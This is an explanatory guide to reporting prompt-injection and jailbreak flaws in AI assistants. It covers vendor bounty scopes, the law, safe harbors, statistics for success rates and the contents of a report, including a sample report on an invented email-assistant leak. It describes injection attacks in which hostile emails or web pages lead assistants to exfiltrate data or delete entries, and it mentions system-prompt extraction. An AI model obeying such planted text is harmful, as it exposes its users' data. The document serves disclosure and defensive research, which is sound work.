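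Anthropic's rules leave the most to interpretation. They exclude "model content and responses", which, read broadly, could cover an injection. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan used injections to steal passwords and access keys from coding tools made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and that all three companies paid him. A researcher reporting an injection to Anthropic is therefore better off describing the stolen key and the code that exposed it, and mentioning that the model followed the injected instructions only as one step in the attack.

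### Harm to others and harm to oneself

All four vendors follow roughly the same rule. They accept attacks that give a stranger some control over another person's assistant, and reject those in which users get the model to produce bad content for themselves. Google's older rules put the second kind out of scope when it happened "in your own session".

Researchers normally test on their own accounts, playing both attacker and victim. This doesn't disqualify a finding, as long as a stranger could have gotten the hostile text to a real user. The case for accepting it is much weaker if the attack works only when the user pastes a long, odd passage into the chat. Microsoft, for example, excludes flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions".

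Vendors have practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks from their bounty programs. Google told SecurityWeek that a reward program is the wrong format for content problems, and its in-product reports record which model was running and in what context. Google also argued, in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. If so, a vendor that offered bounties for them might have to keep paying indefinitely.

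But the line leaves out people who are neither the attacker nor another user. If a jailbroken model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims may never have used the assistant. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that vendors should pay for jailbreaks that yield dangerous information, and for cases where the model tries to help with obviously very harmful acts, even if its answer is wrong.

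Anthropic and OpenAI have partly accepted this argument, but only for the most dangerous cases. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for "universal" jailbreaks, single techniques that work across many harmful questions. A jailbreak must get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers filters and produce detailed answers to the company's test questions about biological threats. Researchers have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they need permission to publish even a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed. The forum post describes a similar OpenAI program that covers only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex and lasts about three months. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared seven model makers and found no bounty for jailbreaks or other model flaws at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

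Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents they examined, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incidents came from a database that relies on news coverage, which favors misinformation over quiet data theft. The researchers recommend that vendors track content problems through separate reporting channels and usage monitoring, but do not ask vendors to put them in scope. This seems sensible, since one example of a biased answer gives an engineer little to repair.

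### Why vendors refuse a report

Among the vendors that gave reasons for excluding AI flaws, Piao and colleagues counted these:

- Eight pointed to a lack of demonstrable impact. Asana, for instance, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- Seven regarded the behavior as expected. The travel company Skyscanner called some issues acceptable for an LLM.
- Five excluded problems that researchers could not reproduce consistently, Meta among them.
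- Four considered the risk low enough to live with. GitHub described this as a trade-off between security and usability.
- Two, including OpenAI, said that they could not fix such problems directly.

Better evidence can often overcome the first and third of these. For example, a report that shows invented bank details arriving at the researcher's own server demonstrates an impact that a screenshot of an odd reply does not. It is harder to overcome a vendor's claim that the behavior is expected. Anthropic warns that when users let Claude Code, its coding agent, accept its own edits automatically, other software on the machine may run the files it changes. Anthropic treats this as the user's responsibility, so it will probably reject a report about it.

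A vendor's claim that nothing can be fixed is least convincing when data has leaked, because the vendor can often block the route the data took without changing the model. Salesforce did this by correcting its list of trusted sites. OpenAI's 2026 rules partly reflect this, since they now accept reports of data theft by injection but still exclude jailbreaks.

Vendors also reject valid reports about problems they already know about. Microsoft may refuse rewards for a pattern of flaws while it works on a broad fix. Anthropic has told researchers that it is reworking how Claude Code asks permission to run commands, and that it will probably close new reports of bypasses as duplicates. Checking for such notices can save a researcher days of work on a flaw that the vendor is about to fix.

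Researchers can usually still report an out-of-scope finding, but without a reward. Microsoft reviews such reports and may credit the researcher publicly if one leads to a fix. A researcher who thinks Microsoft has misread the rules can ask for one re-review within 30 days of the decision. A vendor's promise not to sue may not cover out-of-scope testing, so researchers need to check before they begin.

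### The 50% rule

OpenAI's threshold excludes attacks that would work on real people. A hostile email that succeeds 10% of the time does not qualify under the published standard, though it would steal data from about 100 of every 1,000 users whose assistants read it.

The figure is also less precise than it looks, because an attack's success can depend on what the user asks for, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which request to measure. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was right at the threshold, and a version that worked 40% of the time would probably have been almost as urgent to fix.

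A reliability threshold lets triage staff confirm an attack in a few tries and makes it easier for engineers to tell whether a fix has worked. If an attack rarely succeeded before the fix, a run of failures afterward proves little. A lower threshold would mean many more test runs per report, although a vendor can automate them.

The forum post calls 50% far too high and argues that a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. That example doesn't fit OpenAI's program well, since the program excludes jailbreaks whatever their success rate. The mass email example makes the same point better. The post also quotes OpenAI's detailed rules on Bugcrowd, which are looser than the announcement. They accept high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. A researcher whose attack steals email 30% of the time should probably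 submit it under that clause.

It is not known how often OpenAI uses the clause. According to the post, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports under the program by the time of writing. The author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but also considers low awareness and stinginess. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejects and why. The author asks vendors to publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports with explanations, which would take little effort and spare researchers some guesswork.

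### Four invented findings

These cases show how the rules of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Microsoft's Copilot bounty can lead to different answers.

**A newsletter that steals bank details.** The attack on Marta works in seven tries out of ten. If her assistant were ChatGPT, OpenAI would very likely accept the report, because a third party's text makes the assistant leak sensitive data and the success rate is above 50%. If it were Copilot under a personal account, Microsoft would probably accept it too. The attack needs a click, but users are likely to click a "read more" link. If Marta's firm uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, however, the Copilot bounty doesn't apply. The researcher should still report the flaw to Microsoft, which might pay a standard award.

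**A web page that deletes a calendar entry.** An agent reads a web page and deletes one of the user's appointments in two tries out of ten. That rate is below OpenAI's threshold, and one lost appointment is weak evidence of high impact. Microsoft sets no percentage, but it requires that the flaw be reproducible on the current version, affect someone other than the attacker and be at least moderately severe. This finding could probably meet the first two conditions, but its severity would depend on what else the page could make the agent delete.

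Both programs would refuse a bounty for a report that an assistant gave a user instructions for picking a lock. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information people can easily find with a search engine, and Microsoft would take the report as a content problem, without a bounty. Instructions for a biological weapon would be far more serious, but the public programs would still refuse the report, and the researcher would need to join a private campaign.

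Microsoft excludes attempts by users to extract an assistant's standing instructions. OpenAI accepts flaws that expose its proprietary information, and its announcement mentions information about the model's reasoning in particular. It is unclear whether standing instructions also count, so a researcher could reasonably submit the finding but shouldn't count on a reward. Under its older, clearer rules, Google accepted such findings only when the extracted text contained something sensitive.

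## Testing lawfully and without harming users

A researcher can stay within a program's scope and still harm someone, because an assistant can act on anything it has access to. Other people's assistants may read malicious text meant for one test mailbox, and an email tool may send messages that nobody can recall. Researchers can prevent most of this harm by setting up tests so that mistakes can't affect real people or data.

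### The working rules

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, list the usual duties of a good-faith researcher, such as testing only systems in scope, reporting promptly and leaving other people's data alone. For someone testing the newsletter trick from Marta's case, they lead to roughly these rules:

1. Create separate accounts for the test, one for the attacker and one for the victim. A researcher who plants the hostile text in a public page or shared document may hijack a stranger's assistant. Using a work account is also risky, since the assistant may search colleagues' files.
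2. Fill the victim's account with invented data, such as an email with bank details that belong to nobody. In a real mailbox, a successful attack would send out private messages, including things other people wrote in confidence.
3. Send the data to a server the researcher controls. Free request-logging sites are convenient, but their operators can read whatever arrives. Even the researcher's own server should record as little as possible. Someone who registers a lapsed domain that a vendor still trusts, as Noma did in the Salesforce case, may start receiving requests from real customers.
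4. Never send the hostile text to a real user. An assistant that can send email may also forward the text to everyone in the address book, so the test account should contain only the researcher's own addresses.
5. Leave connected services alone unless their owners agree. Many assistants reach outside calendars and file stores through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. OpenAI requires MCP tests to comply with the terms of service of any third parties. It can permit an attack on ChatGPT, but not on another company's tool that ChatGPT calls. A researcher can often avoid the problem by building a small imitation of the tool with dummy data in it.
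6. Stop once the flaw is clear. When the invented bank details reach the server, there is no need to find out what else the attack could fetch. An attack that runs code on the vendor's machines is especially tempting to continue, and exploring from there could disrupt the service or expose other customers.
7. Delete what the test captured. If other people's data turns up, the rule in Longpre and colleagues' list is to stop, report immediately and delete every copy. Copies collect in server logs, screenshots, backups and the transcripts of any AI tool that helped with the test. The researcher should also remove the hostile text and clear the assistant's memory, or the assistant may act on the instructions weeks later.

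The rule about stopping early limits how far an attack goes, but the researcher can repeat the attack as often as the vendor's usage limits allow, since twenty attempts on the same dummy mailbox expose no more data than one. OpenAI requires that an attack work at least half the time, which a single attempt can't show.

According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy allowed only actions "minimally required" to prove a flaw and told researchers not to exfiltrate data. Read literally, the ban on exfiltration would rule out demonstrating a data leak. Using invented data in the researcher's own account probably respects the purpose of the rule, but asking the vendor first is safer.

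### Terms of service

Users accept the vendor's terms of service when they open an account, and those terms often forbid what a test requires. Longpre and colleagues found that in early 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney prohibited things like jailbreaks and bypassing safeguards. A vendor could sue over a breach, but closing the account is much easier. The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved.

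A ban can also stop unrelated work that depends on the account. Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies and found an appeals process at only three (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney).

### United States law

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which covers access to a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed authorized access merely by misusing information they were entitled to access. Breaking the terms of service by itself is therefore probably not enough for a CFAA claim. If an assistant leaks invented data from a researcher's own mailbox during a test, the researcher has a good argument that all the access was authorized. That argument fails if the attack reaches another customer's mailbox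 or the vendor's internal systems.

In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Testing for injections that steal email probably qualifies because they exploit a security flaw, but testing for biased answers may not. The policy also does not stop companies from suing researchers.

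Copyright law matters because of Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The government considers exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one that would cover tests of generative AI for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing it, mainly because the law probably did not forbid the research in the first place:

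- Researchers who open a new account after a ban log in with valid credentials, so they do not circumvent anything.
- The system appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, even if the prompt defeats the purpose of the safeguards.
- The obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms. Baidu, for example, suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts on its chatbot Ernie, which limited one team's experiment. An exemption would not have restored the accounts.

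The Office also worried that granting an exemption would imply that similar research outside it was illegal. The refusal is therefore more favorable to researchers than it sounds, although a court could disagree with the Office's reading. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It argued that using a jailbreak prompt to extract the standing instructions a model was trained not to reveal would be circumvention. Researchers who test for leaks of those instructions therefore face slightly more legal doubt than those who work with planted emails.

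A separate exemption for good-faith security research was renewed in the same round. It covers research on lawfully acquired devices, or on systems whose owner or operator has authorized the work. The Office declined to interpret it as covering AI trustworthiness research. Because a hosted assistant runs on the vendor's servers, a researcher relying on this exemption will normally need the vendor's permission.

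*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) raises another risk, that these laws could hinder research on AI systems because it can involve feeding them false information. A fake supplier newsletter is false information, although it deceives no person if it is sent to the researcher's own mailbox.

### The EU and the UK

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to access programs or data when the person knows the access is unauthorized, even if it does no damage. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for good-faith research, so written permission from the vendor is very important.

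Directive 2013/40/EU requires EU member states to criminalize intentional access to information systems without right when the intruder gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Legal protection for researchers varies by country. Since 2023, for example, Belgium has protected people who look for flaws without the owner's prior consent if they meet conditions such as prompt reporting. The EU's NIS 2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires each member state to designate a body to coordinate vulnerability disclosure but does not give researchers immunity.

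Data protection law can apply when a tester captures a real person's email. Someone in Manchester who tests an American assistant may have to consider both UK and US law, and the law of a third country if the data belongs to someone there.

### What a safe harbor clause covers

A safe harbor clause is a vendor's promise not to take action against researchers who follow its rules. GitHub promises not to bring civil or criminal action, or notify law enforcement, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It considers research that follows the policy "authorized" under the CFAA and the DMCA, and grants a limited exemption from site policies that the research would otherwise violate. It shares a researcher's identity with third parties only with written permission.

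The word "authorized" is the most useful part of a vendor's promise to researchers, because hacking laws punish unauthorized access. A vendor that has authorized a test would find it hard to sue over it, and a prosecutor would have a weaker case. But the promise binds only the company that makes it. If the attack spreads from the assistant to another company's calendar service, that company can still sue.

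A vendor's safe harbor doesn't bind prosecutors, and some material, such as child sexual abuse material, is illegal to possess whatever the reason. A researcher who comes across such material in a test can't rely on the safe harbor. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material.

A promise not to sue also does not prevent an account ban, which automated monitoring may trigger because it cannot tell a test from an attack. Researchers need to check who decides whether they acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "sole discretion" over this decision, so the company that might sue could also decide that its promise did not apply.

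Safe harbors at that time mostly covered conventional security research. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that still no major developer had comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Data theft by prompt injection is closer to conventional security than a jailbreak is, so it is more likely to qualify, but researchers still need to check that the program's policy covers it.

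### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. The protection applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls.

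The text covers tests of unintended outputs and attempts to bypass safety measures, which HackerOne's older "Gold Standard" text for conventional security research does not explicitly cover. According to HackerOne, a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common research practice. Adopting the text does not change a program's scope, so a company can adopt it and still refuse reports about a particular assistant.

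It is unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. New programs get the older safe harbor by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. The launch announcement named no adopters and mentioned Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer. HackerOne's help page lists the UK Ministry of Defence and General Motors as having a safe harbor, but not specifically the AI version. A researcher can check whether a program has adopted the AI version by looking for the badge on the program's page and reading the text under the "Safe Harbor" tab.

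### The proposal for a wider safe harbor

HackerOne says its AI text follows several published recommendations, including those of Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. Their memo argues that AI companies deter safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Longpre and colleagues had already asked companies for two voluntary commitments in a fuller proposal that March.

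The first is a legal safe harbor much like GitHub's, but it would cover any flaw in an AI system, including output that the usage policy prohibits. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would also make it known that the work was done in good faith.

Under the second, which they call a technical safe harbor, companies would make all reasonable efforts not to ban or otherwise penalize good-faith researchers, offer an appeal, and reinstate anyone they had wrongly suspended. To make this manageable, researchers would register their project in advance, giving their name, affiliation, account key, timeline and any prohibited topics they planned to test. If monitoring flagged the account, staff could compare its activity with the registered plan. Ideally, an independent reviewer would handle appeals within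 a fixed period, such as 30 days. Companies could also let universities or nonprofits approve researchers, as the University of Michigan did for a study using Meta's social media data.

Companies have reason to hesitate to offer legal protection, since a criminal could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what the person actually did, as judged afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it, and the company could still suspend unregistered accounts. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less convincing for bans, because companies have to act while a possible attack is under way, and a registered researcher's account could be stolen or misused.

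Companies also want to protect their intellectual property and sensitive data. Disclosure policies already restrict what researchers may publish, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that admitting more people makes it harder to ensure they all comply. They also say that their proposal assumes US law and that its trade-offs need more empirical study.

There is little evidence that fear stops research. It comes largely from a paper based on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, and its authors note that this sample leaves out people who were deterred altogether. The U.S. Copyright Office found no specific examples in the paper of research that Section 1201 had prevented, and it noted many published studies that had attacked commercial chatbots without apparent trouble. Abandoned projects rarely leave a public record, so this doesn't settle the matter. Still, a careful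 researcher with an in-scope finding seems more likely to face a ban than a lawsuit.

After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the limits unclear. Companies have done less about account bans. In its published descriptions of its AI text, HackerOne mentions exemptions from terms of service but no appeals process for suspended accounts.

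The registration scheme would also suit some researchers better than others, because one test for an exemption is whether the account belongs to a recognized academic or research institution. Someone who works alone, like Rehberger, may not have such an affiliation. For now, lone researchers mostly have to ask the vendor about doubtful cases before testing, as HackerOne advises, and they may not get an answer. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy applied to research and received no reply.

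## Proving the finding and writing the report

When invented bank details arrive at the researcher's own server, the researcher knows that the leak can happen. The vendor's staff don't know this yet, and they have reason to be wary. In August 2026 the security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities from one GitHub repository, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*. The fakes had received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, and had reached the US government's official database. One had received the maximum severity score of 10.

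A real attack on an AI assistant may not work every time, so the vendor's staff can't dismiss a reported flaw as invented just because the attack fails when they rerun it. A report therefore needs a reproduction rate that the vendor can trust and enough detail for its staff to repeat the test.

### Setting up the count

Each attempt should start in a new conversation with the same mailbox, hostile email, user request and settings. The assistant's memory should be off or empty; otherwise, one attempt may influence the next. Vendors can change a hosted assistant without customers noticing, so it helps to finish all the attempts within a day or two and record the time of each.

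Researchers who test a model through its API can often set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word. A temperature of zero makes the answers more uniform and the test easier to repeat, but it also hides attacks that work only occasionally. Customers get the default temperature, so researchers should use it too when they count how often an attack succeeds.

The researcher should write down what counts as success before starting, because the measured success rate can depend heavily on the definition. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time if success meant that the answer contained no standard phrase of refusal, but only 2.7% of the time if a second model had to judge the answer specific and convincing.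 Of the 50 answers they read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

Success is easier to define for a data leak than for a jailbreak, because the data either arrives or doesn't. For the newsletter trick, a good definition of success is that the researcher's server receives the invented account number. Putting a different number in the mailbox for each attempt lets the researcher match every arrival to one attempt. If success is a matter of judgment, such as whether a summary misled the user, a second person should label the replies too. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defenses, three people checked a sample of an automated judge's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.

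The researcher also needs a control, which is the same test without the hostile text. *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of prompt injection tests, includes one. In its email summary task, a small DeepSeek model did what the attacker wanted in 2% of runs with no attack, compared with 79% under the strongest of the simple attacks. For stolen bank details the control should give zero, but it is still worth running because some mail filters open links in incoming messages to check them. A request to the researcher's server therefore doesn't prove that the assistant sent it.

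### Counting every attempt

Researchers usually spend a while adjusting a hostile email before it works. They can leave those practice attempts out of the count, but they should include every attempt made with the final email. If an attack works 40% of the time and a researcher reports only the best of ten batches of five attempts, there is about a 60% chance that the reported success rate will be 80% or higher.

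The same problem arises when a researcher tries several user requests and reports only the one that worked best. A more useful report covers a few ordinary requests chosen in advance, such as "summarize my unread mail", and gives a separate count for each.

The phrase "success rate" can also mislead, because some studies count an attack as successful if it works at least once in several tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, anyone can raise this kind of rate just by trying more often.

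Both figures are useful. The vendor's staff can use the chance per try to judge how often to expect the attack to work when they test it. The chance over many tries is closer to what matters to an attacker who can send a new email every morning. A report should give the chance per try, since the vendor can calculate the other figure from it.

### Has the attack passed 50%?

OpenAI's safety program requires an injection to work at least 50% of the time. If the newsletter trick works 13 times in 20, its measured success rate is 65%, but 20 tries are too few to show that its true rate is well above the threshold. An attack that works half the time would succeed 13 or more times in about one out of eight such samples.

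A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of rates that fit the result. A common choice for success rates is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of tries and *p̂* ("p-hat") is the share that succeeded. The value *z* sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The minus sign gives the lower end and the plus sign the upper end.

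For 13 successes in 20 tries, *p̂* is 0.65 and *z*² is about 3.84. The first two terms add up to 0.746, the part after the ± sign is 0.230, and the denominator is 1.192. The lower end is therefore (0.746 − 0.230) / 1.192, or about 43%, and the upper end is about 82%. Since the interval includes rates both below and above 50%, the test doesn't show whether the attack passes the threshold.

With 65 successes in 100 tries, the share is the same but the interval runs from about 55% to 74%. That does show it.

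For a 50% threshold there is a shortcut. The lower end of the Wilson interval is above 50% whenever *p̂* is greater than 0.5 + 0.98/√*n*, which gives these minimums:

| Tries | Fewest successes needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 200 | 114 | 57% |

So the researcher should choose the number of tries based on the attack's likely success rate. An attack with a true success rate of 65% has only about a one in four chance of reaching 15 successes in 20 tries, but a nearly nine in ten chance of reaching 60 in 100. At two minutes per try, 100 tries take a little over three hours. The researcher should also fix the number in advance, because stopping as soon as the count looks good makes the attack seem stronger than it is.

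Simpler formulas give misleading intervals when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For 20 successes in 20 tries, the textbook formula, based on the normal distribution, gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the attack could never fail. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. *Breaking the Assumptions* uses Wilson intervals for this reason, since several of its rates are close to 0 or 1. But with very few tries, even the Wilson interval can put the lower end a little too high. Four successes out of four give a lower end of 51%, while with the stricter Clopper-Pearson method it takes at least six out of six to get a lower end above 50%.

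All these methods assume that each try has the same chance of success and doesn't affect the others. If the vendor updates the model partway through the count, no formula can correct the result.

In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't state how many tries it expects or ask for an interval, so its staff may well accept 13 out of 20. The interval is still useful in a report because it prepares the vendor for an unlucky rerun. If an attack works 65% of the time and the vendor's staff try it ten times, there is about a one in ten chance that fewer than half of their attempts will succeed. Without the researcher's count, they might conclude that the attack works less than half the time.

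*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event in August 2024 where 495 outside hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had to submit statistically valid reports, and a panel from the model's safety program decided which ones earned a bounty.

### What the report needs

A vendor's staff usually haven't seen the attack when they read the report. Each item below covers something they would otherwise have to ask the researcher.

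| Item | Why the vendor needs it |
|---|---|
| Product, model and version | One model can run in several products, and only some of them may leak. |
| Access route, such as website, app or programming interface | The software around the model differs from one route to another. |
| Date, time and session identifier | Staff can find the attempt in their logs and check which version was running. |
| Settings, including memory and connected services | A permission that is off by default makes the flaw less urgent. |
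| Entry point of the hostile text | It shows who could carry out the attack and where a filter might catch it. |
| Data reached | It largely determines how serious the flaw is. |
| Exfiltration channel | Engineers can often close it without changing the model. |
| Actions the victim must take | An attack that needs no click affects more people. |
| Successes, attempts and control runs | Staff know how many times to try before doubting the report. |
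| Proof with invented data | It demonstrates the leak without exposing anyone. |
| Suggested fix | It gives engineers a starting point and shows that a repair is possible. |

The suggested fix can affect how a flaw is classified. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an independent evaluator, reserves the term "security vulnerability" for problems with a specific technical fix that is feasible to implement. But outside researchers can't see a vendor's code and may be wrong about the cause, so they should separate what they observed from what they infer.

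Researchers should also mention whether they have told anyone else and when they plan to publish. The vendor will act faster if the attack is about to become public.

The hostile text belongs in an attached file, because staff need it to repeat the test. The sample report below is about a flaw in an invented product and omits that attachment.

> **A stranger's email makes Postbox Assistant put the user's bank details into a link**
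>
> Anyone who can email a Postbox user can obtain information from that user's other messages if the user asks for a summary of unread mail and clicks a link in the reply.
>
> - **Product:** Postbox Assistant, web version, personal account, United Kingdom. The settings page lists the model as PB-3. All settings were at default, and memory was off.
> - **Dates:** 2 and 3 December 2026. The attached log lists the time and session identifier of every attempt.
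> - **Entry point:** the body of an email from an unknown sender.
> - **Data reached:** an invented account number in an older message.
> - **Way out:** a link to the tester's server, with the account number encoded in the address.
> - **Steps:** The attacker account sends the attached email to the victim account. The victim account asks, "Summarize my unread mail," and clicks the extra link if one appears.
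> - **Success, as defined before the count:** the server receives the account number planted for that attempt.
> - **Result:** 65 successes in 100 attempts (95% Wilson interval: 55% to 74%). In the 35 failures, the reply had no extra link 22 times, had a link without the number 9 times, and warned the user 4 times. In 50 control runs without the hostile passage, the number never arrived.
> - **Not tested:** the mobile app, work accounts and other wordings of the request.
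> - **Suggested fix:** The assistant could show a link only if its complete address already appears in one of the user's messages. This would not stop an attacker who lists many addresses and has the assistant choose among them.
> - **Disclosure:** No one else has received this report so far. The tester plans to publish after a fix, or on 5 March 2027 at the latest.

The breakdown of failures is useful because it shows the vendor that the assistant detected the attack only four times in 100, so most of the other failures were probably luck. The caveat in the suggested fix comes from Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, which got around a similar restriction.

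### Why the forms fall short

Vendors' forms often don't ask for much of this. For the paper on FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool for reporting AI flaws, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Some belonged to vendors (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), some to security bodies and the rest to public databases of AI incidents. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025, including nine from companies that develop AI. They identified five problems:

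1. Many AI researchers didn't know that the existing channels were there, or which one to use.
2. The systems accept different kinds of flaws and classify them in incompatible ways. Google, for example, sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts only three in its reward program.
3. The forms collect inconsistent information and often omit what the recipient needs.
4. Recipients seldom share reports with others who may have the same flaw.
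5. There is little guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

The details missing from most report forms matter most to a researcher reporting a data leak. Developers told the team that to fix a flaw they need the model, version and access route, as well as the location, because local laws may apply. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, Anthropic's programming interface or another company's product, such as Cursor. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Recipients also said it was critical to know whether the flaw is already public, but only the forms of Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability clearinghouse at Carnegie Mellon University, include this question.

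### One report for several recipients

The FLARE-AI form has eight steps and starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow, so someone reporting a biased AI response doesn't have to describe an attacker.

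Reporters must fill in only six fields but can complete up to 30. The optional ones include session identifiers, steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence and plans for publication. The team tested early versions of the form by having security researchers report real flaws, then added an "unknown" option because outsiders often can't tell which model they are using. It also renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations", because filling in the original seemed like admitting wrongdoing.

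At the end, the reporter downloads the report as a structured file that a recipient's software can read. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report on a server by default. It suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, and the reporter decides which of them should get the report.

In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filing the same flaw with a dozen organizations by hand could take a day or more. Their reporting tool could save much of that work, but the version released on 1 July 2026 is a demo that delivers reports only to the few organizations that have agreed to receive them. Researchers still have to send the file to the others themselves.

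Researchers can report a flaw through VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff review each report, arrange disclosure with affected vendors if warranted, and can issue CVE numbers. That review is valuable when several vendors may share a flaw, because a single vendor has little reason to tell its competitors.

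Easier filing may also bring in more bad reports. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* cites specialists who expect FLARE-AI to struggle to filter out irrelevant reports and to need the backing of bodies with the authority to validate them. An invented flaw like those JFrog found could reach several vendors at once, and each would have to check it. Security researchers also worried during the consultation that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested software that recognizes reports similar in meaning, not just exact copies.

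### Short forms or complete ones

The people who file reports wanted few required questions, while the people who receive them wanted detail. The existing forms range widely, as these examples from the survey show:

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI "Report Content" | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Google AI program | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
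| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

A longer form doesn't necessarily collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's seven-field form on Bugcrowd covers more kinds than OpenAI's "Report Content" form, which has about twice as many fields. FLARE-AI covers the most, but its designers also chose which kinds to count.

The argument for short forms is that people give up on long ones. Researchers in the consultation expected this, but the paper has no figures on how many reports a longer form would prevent, and it leaves FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates and triage to future work. The worry seems most justified for ordinary users, who may have noticed something odd once and can't name the model version. They should get a short form, because a vague report is better than none.

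A researcher who has run 100 attempts already has the details and can add them to the report in minutes. If they are missing, the vendor has to ask for them and wait for a reply, while the flaw stays open and the model may change. A data leak therefore clearly justifies a complete report.

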